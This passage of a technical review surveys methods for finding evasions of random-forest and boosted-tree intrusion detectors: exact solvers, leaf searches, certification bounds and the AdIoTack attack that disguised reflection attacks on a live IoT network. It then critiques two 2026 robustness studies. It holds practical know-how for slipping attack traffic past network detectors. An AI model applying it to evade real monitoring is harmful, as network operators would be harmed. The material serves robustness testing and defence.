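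A fast method for finding evasions that worked on every forest would therefore solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly, which no known method does. Checking a proposed input is easy, because it only has to be run through the forest. The proof doesn't depend on distance, since finding any input with the other label can be hard. An intrusion tester usually already has such an input, a recorded benign flow, but finding an evasion close to the attack flow can still be just as hard.

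The trees in a forest share features, so a value that suits one tree may be wrong for another. A single tree has no such conflicts. Each of its leaves covers a box, with one interval for each feature. The tester computes the distance from the attack flow to every leaf with the other label and takes the smallest, which requires little computation even for a tree with thousands of leaves. If tree C were the whole detector, the tester would have to check only one leaf, because only one has a score below 0.5. That leaf covers $r$ at most 5 and $w$ at least 2, and its $L_\infty$ distance from the attack flow is 3.

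Zhang and colleagues mention another easy case, boosted trees with only one test each. Under $L_\infty$, every feature has its own budget, and each such tree depends on a single feature, so the tester can find the worst value of each feature separately and add up the results.

NP-completeness is a worst-case result. Forests trained on data may be much easier for the solver, so its practical limits have to be measured in experiments.

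### Experiments and solving times

The original experiments used images of handwritten 2s and 6s with 784 pixels each. Kantchelian and colleagues trained a random forest of 80 trees with a maximum depth of 22 and a boosted model of 1,000 trees with a depth of 4, both at least 99.75% accurate. They then computed the smallest change that would cause a misclassification for each of 100 images that all the models in the comparison had classified correctly.

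Under all four distances, evading the two tree ensembles took smaller changes than evading two linear models, a combination of linear classifiers, a support vector machine or a neural network. The distances for the last two came from approximate searches, which may have missed closer evasions, so those models could be easier to evade than they appeared. The distances for the linear models and the combination of linear classifiers were exact, so the comparison with them is firmer.

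The paper calls the solving times acceptable but doesn't list them. It does report that the solver was still running after a day on a six-core processor for one boosted model, which had 1,000 trees with a depth of 6 and was trained on modified images to make it harder to evade.

Zhang and colleagues later timed the exact method on random forests and boosted trees of the same size. The table gives the average time per example under $L_\infty$. The HIGGS dataset contains simulated particle collisions, Covtype describes forest land, and Fashion-MNIST contains images of clothing.

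| Dataset | Trees | Maximum depth | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits 2 and 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.3 s | 29 s |
| Webspam | 100 | 8 | 2.6 s | 28 s |
| HIGGS | 300 | 8 | 21 s | 52 min |
| MNIST, ten digits | 400 | 8 | 21 s | 6 min |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 8 | 34 s | 15 min |
| Covtype | 160 | 8 | 72 s | 10 min |

The number of trees is a poor guide to how long an attack takes. Attacking a forest of 1,000 shallow trees took a third of a second, while attacking one of 160 deeper trees took over a minute. The choice of distance also affects the time, and with $L_2$ the Covtype forest took 30 seconds instead of 72.

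These forests seem easy to attack, but they were also quite weak classifiers. The forest for 2s and 6s had an accuracy of 96.3%, compared with 99.8% for the much deeper forest in the original experiments. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) tuned their models first and found random forests harder to attack than boosted trees. They gave the exact method six hours to attack 10,000 examples per dataset, and for the random forest it didn't finish on six of the ten datasets. Intrusion detection forests are often 16 to 20 levels deep, so the short times in the table may not apply to them.

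### Changing one feature at a time

Kantchelian and colleagues also offer a fast approximate method for $L_0$. It finds the single feature change that lowers the score most, makes that change, and repeats until the flow evades detection. On the example forest, it first lowers $r$ to 5, which reduces the sum of the leaf scores from 2.6 to 1.8. Raising either $s$ or $w$ then brings the sum to 1.2. The result changes two features, the fewest possible, but its $L_\infty$ distance is 3 rather than 2.

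The algorithm passes through each tree once and follows only the branches that need at most one changed feature. This is faster than running the whole forest again to try every threshold. For 1,000 trees with 15 tests each, the published formulas imply nearly 300 times less work. The algorithm doesn't guarantee the smallest number of changes, because two features may help only when they change together.

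### Moving between neighbouring leaves

The leaf tuple attack by Zhang and colleagues starts with a flow that already evades detection and moves it closer to the original flow. A leaf tuple is a list with one leaf from each tree. The flows that reach all of those leaves form a box, and the point in the box closest to the original flow is easy to compute feature by feature.

1. Find 20 random evading flows and pull each one towards the original with a binary search.
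2. Write down the leaf that the flow reaches in each tree.
3. Find the trees whose thresholds stop the flow from moving closer. For each of these, try every other leaf that is compatible with the remaining trees' leaves.
4. Among the new tuples that still evade, move to the one closest to the original flow. Stop when none is closer.
5. Keep the best result from the 20 starts.

Suppose the search on the example forest starts at the benign flow with $r=2$, $s=6$ and $w=5$. The closest flow with the same leaves is $r=5$, $s=3$ and $w=2$, at an $L_1$ distance of 5. Switching tree C to the leaf for rates above 5 allows $r=6$, $s=3$ and $w=1$, where the leaf scores sum to 1.4 and the distance is 3. This is the optimum, which the search has reached in one move.

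The search can get stuck from a different starting point. From $r=5$, $s=2$ and $w=2$, at a distance of 4, every closer tuple that differs in one leaf sets off the alarm. To reach the optimum, the search would have to change the leaves in trees B and C at the same time. The implementation uses several starts and random jumps to escape such dead ends.

The attack guarantees only that no valid combination of leaves pooled from all the final tuple's closer neighbours, including those that set off the alarm, gives a closer evasion. In the stuck example, the pool doesn't include tree B's leaf for large packets, because raising $s$ alone increases the distance. The guarantee therefore holds even though the search missed the optimum.

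On Zhang and colleagues' forests, the average distance was 1.00 to 1.17 times the exact minimum under $L_\infty$ and at most 1.07 times under $L_2$. The 1.17 is imprecise because it comes from averages rounded to 0.007 and 0.006. Each attack took less than a tenth of a second. On boosted trees, the $L_\infty$ distance was up to 2.15 times the minimum. On the boosted model of ten digits, the ratio was 2.07, compared with 8.36 for HopSkipJump, which uses only labels and took longer.

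Leaf search is therefore a good first attack on a forest. Its failure to find an evasion within the budget still doesn't certify anything.

### Bounds from overlapping boxes

Certification needs a method that errs in the other direction. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) develops one from the fact that leaves are boxes. If every two boxes in a set overlap, then all of them share at least one point, so checking the leaves in pairs is enough to determine whether one flow can reach them all.

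This turns evasion into a graph problem. Each leaf within the budget is a node, and a line joins two leaves from different trees if their boxes overlap. If a set has one leaf from each tree and all of them are joined to one another, some real inputs reach every leaf in the set. The tester needs the lowest total score of any such set. Finding it exactly is still hard, but computing a lower bound takes less computation.

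The simplest lower bound on the forest's score adds up the lowest reachable leaf in each tree, without checking whether one input can reach them all. Suppose tree A's two scores were swapped, so that high rates scored 0.3 and low rates 0.9, and $s$ had to stay at 2 while $r$ and $w$ could take any value. The lowest reachable leaves would then score 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. Their sum is 1.2, below the alarm threshold of 1.5, so the bound cannot rule out evasion. But no input can reach all three leaves, because the 0.3 leaf needs a rate above 6 and the 0.1 leaf needs a rate of at most 5.

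Treating trees A and C as a group removes the conflict. Their lowest compatible scores are 0.9 and 0.1, which add up to 1.0. Adding tree B's 0.8 gives a bound of 1.8, so the tester has proved that no evasion exists. Larger groups give tighter bounds but require checking more combinations.

Zhang and colleagues compared these bounds with exact results on nine standard boosted models. Under $L_\infty$, the average distance the method certified was at least 75% of the exact minimum on seven datasets, 50% on HIGGS and 25% on Webspam. The method took at most 14 seconds per example on average for any model. A later extension to other distances was sometimes much looser. Under $L_1$, it certified a tenth of the true distance for 2s and 6s. None of these comparisons included random forests.

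A tester can combine the methods. A flow is safe if the budget is smaller than its certified distance, and unsafe if leaf search finds an evasion within the budget. Only the remaining flows need the exact solver.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Testing a detector means attacking the same forest with thousands of flows. Cascioli and colleagues noticed that successful attacks repeatedly change the same features. In two of their datasets, fewer than 10% of the features were changed in more than 5% of the attacks. Their method learns which features successful attacks usually change and searches those first.

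1. Attack a first batch of 100 examples and count how often each feature changes.
2. Select the most frequently changed 5% of features.
3. Attack another 100 examples using only those features. If the restricted search misses too many evasions that the full search finds, enlarge the selection to 10%, 20%, 30% and at most 40%.
4. For every remaining example, hold the other features at their original values and remove the branches that have become unreachable.
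5. Search the smaller trees with a short time limit.

In the example forest, holding $w$ at 1 reduces tree C to two leaves, 0.9 for rates above 5 and 0.7 otherwise. The exact program then has one fewer test and one fewer leaf, and still finds the evasion with $r=6$ and $s=3$.

Any evasion of the smaller trees also evades the full forest, since the removed branches don't affect either flow's score. A failure on the smaller trees is inconclusive, because an evasion may require changing one of the fixed features. What Cascioli and colleagues call the pruned mode searches only the smaller trees. The mixed mode runs the full search after every failure or timeout, so it finds an evasion whenever the full search would, but not always the closest one. If the selection contained $r$ and $w$ but not $s$, it would return the flow at an $L_\infty$ distance of 3 without searching for the one at 2.

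They applied the method to the exact program and to Veritas, a faster search by Devos, Meert and Davis (2021). Veritas also combines compatible leaves but looks for the most confident error within a budget instead of the closest evasion. With a budget of 3.5 on the example forest, its target would be $r=5$, $s=3$ and $w=2$, which has the lowest possible score, 0.2.

| Search on random forests | Speed-up, pruned mode | Speed-up, mixed mode |
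|---|---|---|
| Exact program | 2.7 to 25.4 times | 1.0 to 7.2 times |
| Veritas | 2.9 to 35.9 times | 1.0 to 4.5 times |

The pruned mode missed 6.4% of evasions on average across both model types, and 11.8% at worst. Mixed mode is better for measuring robustness, because missed evasions would make the detector look more robust than it is. On forests, mixed mode had to run the full search for 22% of examples, which explains why it sometimes saved no time. Speed-ups on the six datasets where the exact method ran out of time are hard to interpret, because there is no complete run to compare them with.

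### Checking the whole input space

All the methods so far start from a particular flow, so their results depend on which flows the tester picks. Sensitivity verification instead checks whether any two possible inputs differ only in chosen features but get very different scores. For an intrusion detector, the tester could choose a feature that attackers can easily control.

*Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier tools that look for one such pair. A single pair gives little evidence of how common the problem is, so the paper's own tool, XCount, counts the cells that belong to such a pair.

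In the example forest, suppose the chosen feature is $r$, the pair may lie on opposite sides of one threshold, and the scores must differ by more than 0.25. Crossing $r=6$ changes the score by only 0.2. Crossing $r=5$ changes it by 0.267 if $w$ is at least 2 and by 0.067 otherwise. Two pairs of cells therefore meet the conditions, one with small $s$ and one with large $s$, so four of the 12 cells are sensitive.

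Only one of these pairs crosses the alarm threshold, with scores of 0.4 and 0.667. The other pair scores 0.2 and 0.467, and neither score raises an alarm. So a sensitive cell is a warning about the model, but not necessarily an evasion. The count also gives every cell the same weight, whether it covers most of the traffic or contains only records that no network could produce.

XCount breaks the count into smaller problems. Each one fixes the chosen feature to two intervals and removes the branches that those intervals rule out. XCount then samples from the solutions and corrects for cells that appear in several of the smaller problems. Its estimate falls within a chosen error of the true count with a chosen probability. In their experiments, Naik and colleagues set the error to 10% and the probability to at least 90%.

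With a limit of 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per problem, XCount solved 1,552 of 3,194 problems (49%), and the best general-purpose counting tool solved 721. The problems used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths of 3 to 6. The method also applies to random forests, but one with 200 trees and a depth of 20 would be far larger than any ensemble in the test.

### AdIoTack, an attack on a live traffic model

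In *AdIoTack*, Pashamokhtari, Batista and Habibi Gharakheili (2022) built a white-box attack on tree ensembles that monitor connected devices and ran it on a real network. Unlike the detectors discussed so far, theirs learned only from benign traffic. Every minute, a random forest uses 16 packet and byte counts to guess which of nine devices produced the traffic. The system raises an alarm if an unusually low share of trees agree on the device. An attacker therefore has to send attack traffic that most trees still recognise as the device's normal behaviour.

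The attacks in the study are reflection attacks, which trick a device into sending large numbers of replies to a victim. AdIoTack begins with the minimum traffic the attack needs. It goes through the trees one at a time, looking for a path that ends at the right device and agrees with all the conditions collected so far. If it finds one, it adds the path's conditions to the list. Otherwise, it skips the tree. Finally, it takes a flow that meets all the conditions and tests it on the complete forest.

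The search never revises an earlier choice, so the order of the trees matters. If tree A's scores in the example forest were swapped, starting with tree A would commit the search to a rate above 6 and rule out tree C's low-scoring leaves. AdIoTack reduces this problem by shuffling the trees and searching again. Searching each order took about 1.5 to 2.2 minutes, depending on the attack.

Several further constraints keep the result realistic.

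- The byte and packet counts must imply a frame size between 64 and 1,518 bytes, as on an Ethernet network.
- The average frame size must be a whole number, because the tool sends packets of equal size.
- The attack can add traffic but can't remove what the device has already sent in that minute. If the device has exceeded one of the upper limits, the plan no longer works.

These rules fit the detector well because its features are simple totals, which an attacker can raise by sending more packets. Detectors that use standard deviations or gaps between packets would be harder to satisfy.

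The offline search found ways to hide both types of attack for most of the nine devices. It found none for a Philips Hue lightbulb, where about 98% of the trees have to agree. Because the search is greedy, this doesn't prove that the lightbulb is safe.

On the live network, the attack couldn't run against three devices because one camera's traffic had already exceeded a limit and technical network problems stopped the attack on the other two. Pashamokhtari and colleagues show results for three of the remaining devices. Over 22 minutes, the detector missed the disguised attack in every minute except one on one device. It caught undisguised attacks of the same size. The published success rate of at least 95% applies to devices on which the attack could run, and to an attacker who knows when each one-minute measurement begins. When the timing was off by 30 seconds, the success rate against a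 motion sensor dropped to 23%.

The detector's false-positive rate is unclear, since a table gives 9% and the text gives 0.09%. At one decision per minute, a 9% rate would mean about 130 false alarms a day for each device, while 0.09% would mean about one. Evading a detector with a 9% rate would be more impressive, but few operators would run one.

The search also showed that the forest was vulnerable because many leaves had no upper limit on traffic. Training only on benign flows rarely produces tests for volumes above those in the training data. Pashamokhtari and colleagues added limits based on the highest values in that data, without retraining the trees. The patched forest detected 92% of the disguised attacks. The largest attack that still got through had 636 packets a minute, whereas the original forest put no limit on attack size. If a device's normal traffic grows beyond the training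 data, the limits will cause false alarms.

### The methods compared

All of these methods need the complete model, and the table lists what else they require. The times come from different models and computers, so they show only the rough scale.

| Method | Also needs | Guarantee | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact program | nothing | closest evasion or a proof that none exists, if it finishes | 0.01 to 72 s per example on fairly shallow forests, much longer on some other models |
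| One feature at a time | nothing | none on the number of changes | grows slightly faster than the size of the model |
| Leaf tuple search | a flow that already evades | real evasion, best only among certain nearby leaves | under 0.1 s per example on forests |
| Overlapping boxes | nothing | proof that no evasion exists within a certain distance | up to 14 s per example on standard boosted trees |
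| Veritas | a budget | any evasion it finds is real | about 0.01 to 1 s per example on forests |
| Feature reuse, mixed mode | many flows to attack | finds an evasion if the full search does | up to 7 times faster than the exact program on forests |
| XCount | chosen features and a score gap | count within a stated error and probability | solved 49% of problems within 30 minutes |
| AdIoTack | traffic rules and the device's current traffic | checks each result on the forest, but failure proves nothing | 1.5 to 2.2 minutes per tree order |

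## Judging a robustness result: two studies of 2026 that disagree

Two preprints disagree about whether random forests withstand small changes to traffic. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, report that transferred FGSM examples cut a forest's accuracy from 99.98% to 26.8% at a budget of 0.01. Zaro reports certified detection of at least 99.8% for a forest at a budget of 0.2. Raj, Bastian and colleagues recommend neural networks for hostile environments, while Zaro finds tree ensembles the safer choice.

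Both results can be correct, because the studies ran different tests on different forests. Some details of the first result also suggest something other than a successful transfer attack.

### The two designs

| | Raj and colleagues | Zaro |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | ACI-IoT-2023, a home network of connected devices | corrected CIC-IDS2017, without duplicates |
| Task | name one of 12 classes | attack or benign |
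| Features | 30, including flow ID, ports and timestamp | 82, without these identifiers |
| Features the attacker changes | the whole vector | 42 |
| Unit of $\varepsilon$ | standard deviations of the feature | standard deviations of its logarithm |
| Attacks on the forest | FGSM and PGD, transferred from a neural network | the same two by transfer, two searches and an exact program |
| Measure | accuracy over all test flows | share of attack flows detected |
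| Operating point | the class with the most votes | 1% false alarms |
| Random-change control | Gaussian noise, without figures for the forest | random signs with the same budget |
| Runs | one seed | five seeds |

The measures also count different errors. Raj and colleagues include benign flows flagged as attacks and attacks mistaken for other attacks, while Zaro counts only attack flows that raise no alarm.

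The operating point also affects how far an attacker has to move. Lowering the example forest's threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would let only flows with $r$ at most 5, $s$ at least 3 and $w$ at least 2 evade, and would raise the smallest $L_\infty$ distance from 2 to 3. A forest that separates its training classes almost perfectly gives most benign flows very low scores, so a 1% false-alarm rate can mean a low threshold. Some of the robustness Zaro measured may therefore come from the threshold.

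The first study's comparison between models also has problems. Raj and colleagues attacked each neural network with its own gradients but attacked the forest only by transfer. Their "CNN" has six fully connected layers and no convolutions, so its results can't support a recommendation for convolutional networks. They also list CLEVER scores as a measure of certified robustness. CLEVER normally estimates the smallest change to an input that would alter a model's prediction, but their version averages the distances between flows of the same class. The calculation doesn't involve a model, so it can't certify a model's robustness.

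### Why 0.01 can be larger than 0.2

Raj and colleagues subtract each feature's mean and divide by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.01 is therefore 1% of a standard deviation, not 1% of the feature's range as they describe it. The attack can add or subtract this amount whatever the feature's original value.

Zaro takes logarithms first, so the budget limits the ratio between the old and new values. With a budget of 0.2, the attack can multiply or divide $1+|x|$ by about 1.9 for a typical feature.

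Suppose that forward packet counts have a standard deviation of 1,000, because a few flows are enormous. The two budgets then allow these ranges.

| Original packet count | 0.01 on the plain scale | 0.2 on the logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 to 14 | about 2 to 8 |
| 10,000 | 9,990 to 10,010 | about 5,300 to 19,000 |

The budget of 0.01 allows the larger change to the short flow, even a negative packet count, but almost no change to the long flow. Most flows are short, so the first study's "minimal" change may be large on features with a few extreme values. Its size depends on each feature's standard deviation, which Raj and colleagues do not give.

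### What an accuracy of 26.8% could mean

The first study's test set has 246,283 flows, of which 66,299, or 26.9%, are benign. A detector that answered "benign" to every flow would therefore have an accuracy of 26.9%. Its precision on the benign class would be 0.269 and its recall 1, so its F1 there would be

$$\frac{2 \times 0.269 \times 1}{0.269+1} = 0.424.$$

All the other classes would have an F1 of zero, so the average F1 weighted by class size would be 0.269 × 0.424, or 0.114. The forest's published results are close to these figures in almost every run.

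| | Accuracy | Weighted precision | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "benign" (calculated) | 0.269 | 0.072 | 0.114 |
| FGSM, 0.01 | 0.268 | 0.728 | 0.116 |
| FGSM, 0.05 | 0.266 | 0.262 | 0.112 |
| FGSM, 0.1 | 0.266 | 0.446 | 0.112 |
| PGD, 0.01 | 0.269 | 0.790 | 0.118 |
| PGD, 0.05 | 0.266 | 0.489 | 0.112 |
| PGD, 0.1 | 0.280 | 0.797 | 0.139 |

The totals suggest that the attacked forest labelled nearly everything as benign, but Raj and colleagues do not report this.

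Only the precision column doesn't match, but a few correct attack labels would explain it. Port scans make up 35.8% of the test flows. If the forest correctly labelled just ten flows as port scans and gave no other flows that label, that class alone would add 0.358 to the weighted precision, while accuracy would rise by only 0.00004.

The class-level text is harder to reconcile with the inference. Raj and colleagues write that at 0.01, benign classification "essentially failed completely" and every category except brute force had an F1 below 0.4. A forest that always predicted "benign" would instead have an F1 of 0.424 on benign traffic and zero on brute force. But they also report that most classes fell to an F1 near zero at 0.1, which fits the inference.

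Another pattern could produce the same totals. The five denial-of-service classes make up 26.7% of the test flows. A forest that labelled all of these correctly and spread every other flow over the five classes in proportion to their size would have an accuracy of 0.267 and a weighted F1 of 0.112. That would be a strange coincidence, and it would give denial-of-service traffic an F1 of 0.42, which also contradicts the text. "Always benign" remains the simplest explanation, but only the confusion matrix can confirm it, because it counts the flows for each pair of true and predicted labels.

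### Signs that the attack did not transfer

If the inference is right, the forest missed nearly all of the 179,984 attack flows. But its errors don't look inherited from the neural network.

FGSM moves each flow away from its true label, so it pushes benign flows towards the attack classes. This worked on the neural network, whose F1 on benign traffic fell to about 0.2 at a budget of 0.1. If the same changes had fooled the forest, it should have classified many benign flows as attacks. Instead, on this reading, it still classified them as benign.

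The size of the effect is also odd. At 0.01, the neural network classified 95.5% of the modified flows correctly, and the forest only 26.8%. So for at least 68.7% of the flows, the forest was wrong and the neural network, whose gradient was used to modify them, was right. In Alatawi's transfer experiment, by contrast, fewer modified flows evaded the forest than evaded the neural network.

A budget ten times as large did no more damage to Raj and colleagues' forest. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* transferred the same two attacks from a neural network to a random forest that detects malware, and there success rose with the budget, with FGSM peaking at 52.9%. Raj and colleagues take their forest's immediate, flat collapse as proof that its threshold-based boundaries are brittle, but it could equally mean that the forest fails after any small change, whatever its direction.

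Testing the forest on random noise would distinguish these explanations. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 also cut accuracy to about 27%, the neural network's gradient would have nothing to do with the collapse. Raj and colleagues describe adding such noise to the test flows, with standard deviations of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, but give no results for the forest. They do mark the forest as unsuitable under distribution shift, a heading that covers the noise test, so it may have failed that test too.

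### Flow IDs, ports and timestamps

A forest could be this sensitive if it relies on features that identify a flow instead of describing its behaviour. The first study includes several such features. Its preprocessing turns each flow ID into an integer and each timestamp into seconds since 1970, then standardises the numerical features. FGSM changes all of them at once, and Raj and colleagues do not mention excluding any features from the attack.

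A small change to an identifier can have a large effect. If destination ports have a standard deviation of 20,000, a step of 0.01 standard deviations turns port 80 into 280 or −120, and the modified flow no longer goes to the web server it was attacking.

The timestamp is the most likely cause. *ACI-IoT-2023*, the dataset's own paper, reports that the traffic was collected over five days. The files in the Army Cyber Institute's *ACI IoT Network Traffic Dataset 2023* include attack timesheets, so the attacks followed a schedule that a model could learn. If the flows were spread evenly over the five days, the standard deviation of the timestamp would be about 35 hours, and a step of 0.01 would move a flow by 21 minutes. That could move it from a short attack window into a period with only benign traffic. Larger steps would move it further away but do no more damage, which would explain the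 flat results.

*Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) shows how trees use such a schedule. The study used 3.6 million flows from connected devices, with each kind of attack recorded in its own period. A tree can isolate a period with two tests, one for its start and one for its end, and then test the traffic inside it. Roy and Minu measured the F1 score in percent, giving the attack and benign classes equal weight. No capture session appeared in both the training and test data.

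| Model | Traffic behaviour only | With timestamps |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.6 | 97.4 |
| LightGBM | 92.6 | 99.3 |
| Neural network | 92.6 | 84.1 |
| Linear model | 90.6 | 90.6 |

Only the tree ensembles gained from the timestamps. This fits the first study, where the forest had the highest accuracy before the attack and the largest loss after it. The evidence is limited because Roy and Minu used three random seeds, and the behaviour-only scores of the three nonlinear models had a standard deviation of 8.2 points. Their experiment gives less reason to suspect the flow ID, because removing machine addresses hardly changed the forest's score, even though one machine sent 99.5% of the attack flows, excluding one attack category.

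*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a larger effect on Kitsune, a dataset that joins separate recordings of different attacks. A model trained on ports, addresses and timestamps had an average F1 of 0.984 across the classes, which fell to 0.662 without the absolute timestamp. The same check on UNSW-NB15, which also contains absolute times, found no such problem. So a timestamp doesn't always reveal the class, and the evidence from other datasets doesn't prove that it caused the collapse on ACI-IoT-2023.

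If the timestamp did cause it, the forest would have a more basic weakness than evasion. An attacker wouldn't need a neural network to find the right change, because an ordinary attack at an unfamiliar time would be enough. Every flow recorded after the training period would have a later timestamp than any in the training data.

A fault in the test procedure could produce the same result. If the attack code scaled the features differently from the forest's training data, the forest might give nearly every flow the same label at every budget. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but no published result rules it out.

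### How Zaro tested the trees

Zaro began with about 2.1 million flows and removed 384,774, nearly all of them exact duplicates. His forest had 100 trees, and for each seed it trained on 80,000 benign flows and up to 15,000 flows from each of six attack families.

The attacks range from random changes to an exact search. SimBA's fixed steps can skip a favourable interval, so Zaro added a search that reads the trees' thresholds and tries values just below and above them, up to 24 per feature. Finally, he ran the mixed-integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues. The table shows the percentage of attack flows the forest still detected.

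| Attack on the forest | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random signs | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FGSM, transferred | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| PGD, transferred | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SimBA | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Threshold search | 99.7 | 99.3 |
| Exact program (certified) | 99.8 to 99.9 | 98.8 to 99.3 |

Across both tree ensembles, both budgets and all five seeds, the exact program found 55 evasions that worked on the real model and left 49 flows undecided. Both numbers are small compared with the total of about 20,600 searches, estimated from the design's limit of 200 flows per family. For the lower figure in each range, undecided flows count as possible evasions.

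At 0.2, the threshold search left XGBoost with 99.7% detection, but the exact program certified 100.0%. If both had used the same flows and limits, the program should have found every evasion that the search found. The two may have used different samples or enforced the rules differently. The 0.3-point gap doesn't threaten the main result, but the study should explain it because it uses the exact program to confirm the searches.

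The neural networks did worse. At 0.5, SimBA reduced detection to 18.7% for one and 66.7% for the other. Both figures are lower than under white-box PGD, which is a warning sign that the gradient attack was weak. However, SimBA also ran on fewer flows, with a larger share from the rare families. The neural networks' true robustness may be lower still, because Zaro had no exact search for them.

### Checking whether the modified flows were consistent

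Zaro also checked eight arithmetic identities between features. All eight held for every unmodified test flow. Even at the smallest budget, 0.05, every attack made at least 74% of the flows break an identity that involved a changed feature. The highest share across all attacks and budgets was 93%.

He then repeated most of the attacks and recalculated the dependent features after every step. At 0.5, the forest's detection under SimBA was 99.7% with this repair and 99.8% without it, so the inconsistent flows had not made the forest look weaker or stronger than it was. He did not repeat the threshold search or describe an exact search with the identities enforced.

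Such an audit would be useful in the first study too. Raj and colleagues suggest that an attacker could plausibly make changes of this size, but later concede that all their FGSM and PGD attacks would produce broken packets.

### What the certificate does not cover

The rules in the exact program leave out some changes that a real attacker would cause. They allow the attacker to change the number of forward packets but not the down/up ratio, which compares backward traffic with forward traffic. Sending twice as many forward packets would normally change that ratio. The rules also keep the TCP flag counts fixed, although nearly every extra TCP packet carries an acknowledgement flag and would raise the count of that flag.

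As Zaro argues, his rules favour the attacker by including some features that depend partly on the victim, but they also restrict the attacker by fixing the ratio and flag counts. A real flow with more packets can lie outside the region the program searched, so the 99.8% is not a guarantee against everything an attacker can do by sending more traffic.

These fixed features may also explain the forest's robustness. Zaro suggests that many splits use backward traffic and flags, which his attacker can't change, but says he has not verified this. Similarly, an attacker who can change only $s$ and $w$ never evades the example forest.

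Even if the explanation is right, those features may describe the machines that produced the attack rather than the attack itself. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* treats server flags and TCP window sizes as features that might identify the recording environment. With only the time-to-live fields removed, a detector trained on one network had an F1 of 0.05 on another. After the researchers also removed packet-length fields, server flags and window sizes, its F1 rose to 0.81. On the original network, its F1 stayed at 0.997 throughout. Zaro kept flags and initial window sizes as features and held them fixed during the attack. If his forest uses them to recognise particular machines, its apparent robustness may not carry over to other networks. An attacker can also configure the initial window size on their own machine, so holding it fixed is an assumption about the attacker's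 skill.

### Robustness and unseen attacks

Researchers sometimes use modified versions of known attacks as a substitute for new ones. Zaro planned to do the same and held back some attack families only as a check. The check failed, and the difference between the two tests became the main subject of the study.

For each of the six families, he retrained the detector without that family and reset the threshold to give 1% false alarms. He then measured what percentage of the missing family's flows the detector caught, averaged over five seeds.

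| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 98.8 | 97.9 |
| Distributed denial of service | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Port scan | 48.1 | 9.7 |
| Brute force | 57.3 | 4.2 |
| Botnet | 94.0 | 20.6 |
| Web attack | 58.8 | 8.7 |
| Average | 76.2 | 40.2 |

Both tree ensembles detected 99.7% of known attacks under the strongest adversarial attack at budgets up to 0.2, yet the forest caught almost twice as many flows from unseen families. A robustness test would therefore not have revealed this difference. The two neural networks averaged 25.8% and 22.8% on the unseen families.

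The two tests cover different regions of the feature space. A robustness test checks flows close to known attacks, but a new attack can lie anywhere. In the example forest, a slow attack with large packets, at $r=3$, $s=5$ and $w=4$, has a score of 0.2 and raises no alarm. A proof that every flow near $r=8$, $s=2$ and $w=1$ is safe would not reveal this missed attack.

Distributed denial of service is easy to detect even when it is left out of the training data, probably because ordinary denial of service is still there. The averages therefore depend on which families count as separate. They also hide large differences between seeds. The forest caught 81% to 85% of unseen port scans with two of the seeds and 23% to 26% with the other three. The botnet and web-attack figures are especially uncertain because they come from only 221 and 32 test flows per seed.

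The area under the ROC curve, which summarizes performance over all thresholds, would have hidden the problem. For unseen families it was 0.963 for the forest and 0.966 for XGBoost, so XGBoost appears marginally better. Most unseen attacks scored higher than most benign flows, but many did not score higher than the most suspicious 1% of benign flows.

Training only on benign traffic didn't solve the problem. At the same false-alarm rate, an isolation forest caught 10.5% of the unseen attacks on average. An autoencoder, a neural network that flags flows it cannot reconstruct well, caught 4.6%. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the random forest averaged 83.3% and XGBoost 71.0%, still well below their robustness scores of 99.8% and 99.1%.

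These experiments keep the same network and measuring software, so they test only how detectors handle new attacks. Moving to another network is a separate test and can reverse a ranking. *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* compared XGBoost with RoBERTa, a small language model that read each flow as text. The two models did equally well on the network they were trained on. On another network, XGBoost's F1 was 15 points higher, and RoBERTa raised false alarms on 78% of benign flows. Under evasion attacks, RoBERTa's F1 was about 17 points higher.

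### What would settle the disagreement

Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to threshold-based splits, but all ordinary random forests have these, including Zaro's, which resisted nearly every permitted change. Such splits therefore can't make a forest collapse on their own, and something else must contribute, such as the features, the permitted changes, the scaling or a fault in the test. Zaro's result doesn't show that the forest in the first study was robust, because that forest used different features on a different network.

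Raj and colleagues say their code, trained models and outputs are available, so another team could narrow down the cause without training new models.

1. Run the unmodified test flows through the attack code with a budget of zero. If accuracy isn't 99.98%, the procedure has a fault.
2. Print the forest's confusion matrix at 0.01. This would show whether it labels almost everything as benign.
3. Replace the signs of the gradient with random signs. If accuracy still falls to about 27%, the direction of the attack doesn't matter.
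4. Repeat FGSM with the timestamp held at its original value, then with the flow ID and ports held as well. If accuracy recovers, those features caused the collapse.

In the next experiment, the team would retrain the forest on ACI-IoT-2023 twice, once with the identifiers and once without. It would set both forests to 1% false alarms and run the exact program on them with the same limits in raw units, such as packets and seconds. If detection collapses only in the forest with identifiers, the two studies agree about forests that classify traffic by its behaviour. If it collapses in both, the disagreement comes from the data or from what the attacker may change.

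Zaro's explanation needs a similar test. He could train a forest on only the 42 features the attacker controls and repeat the exact search. He could also keep the original forest and let the down/up ratio and flag counts change along with the packets. A large fall in certified detection in either test would mean that much of the reported robustness came from features the attacker was not allowed to change.

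## Training and guarding a forest against evasion

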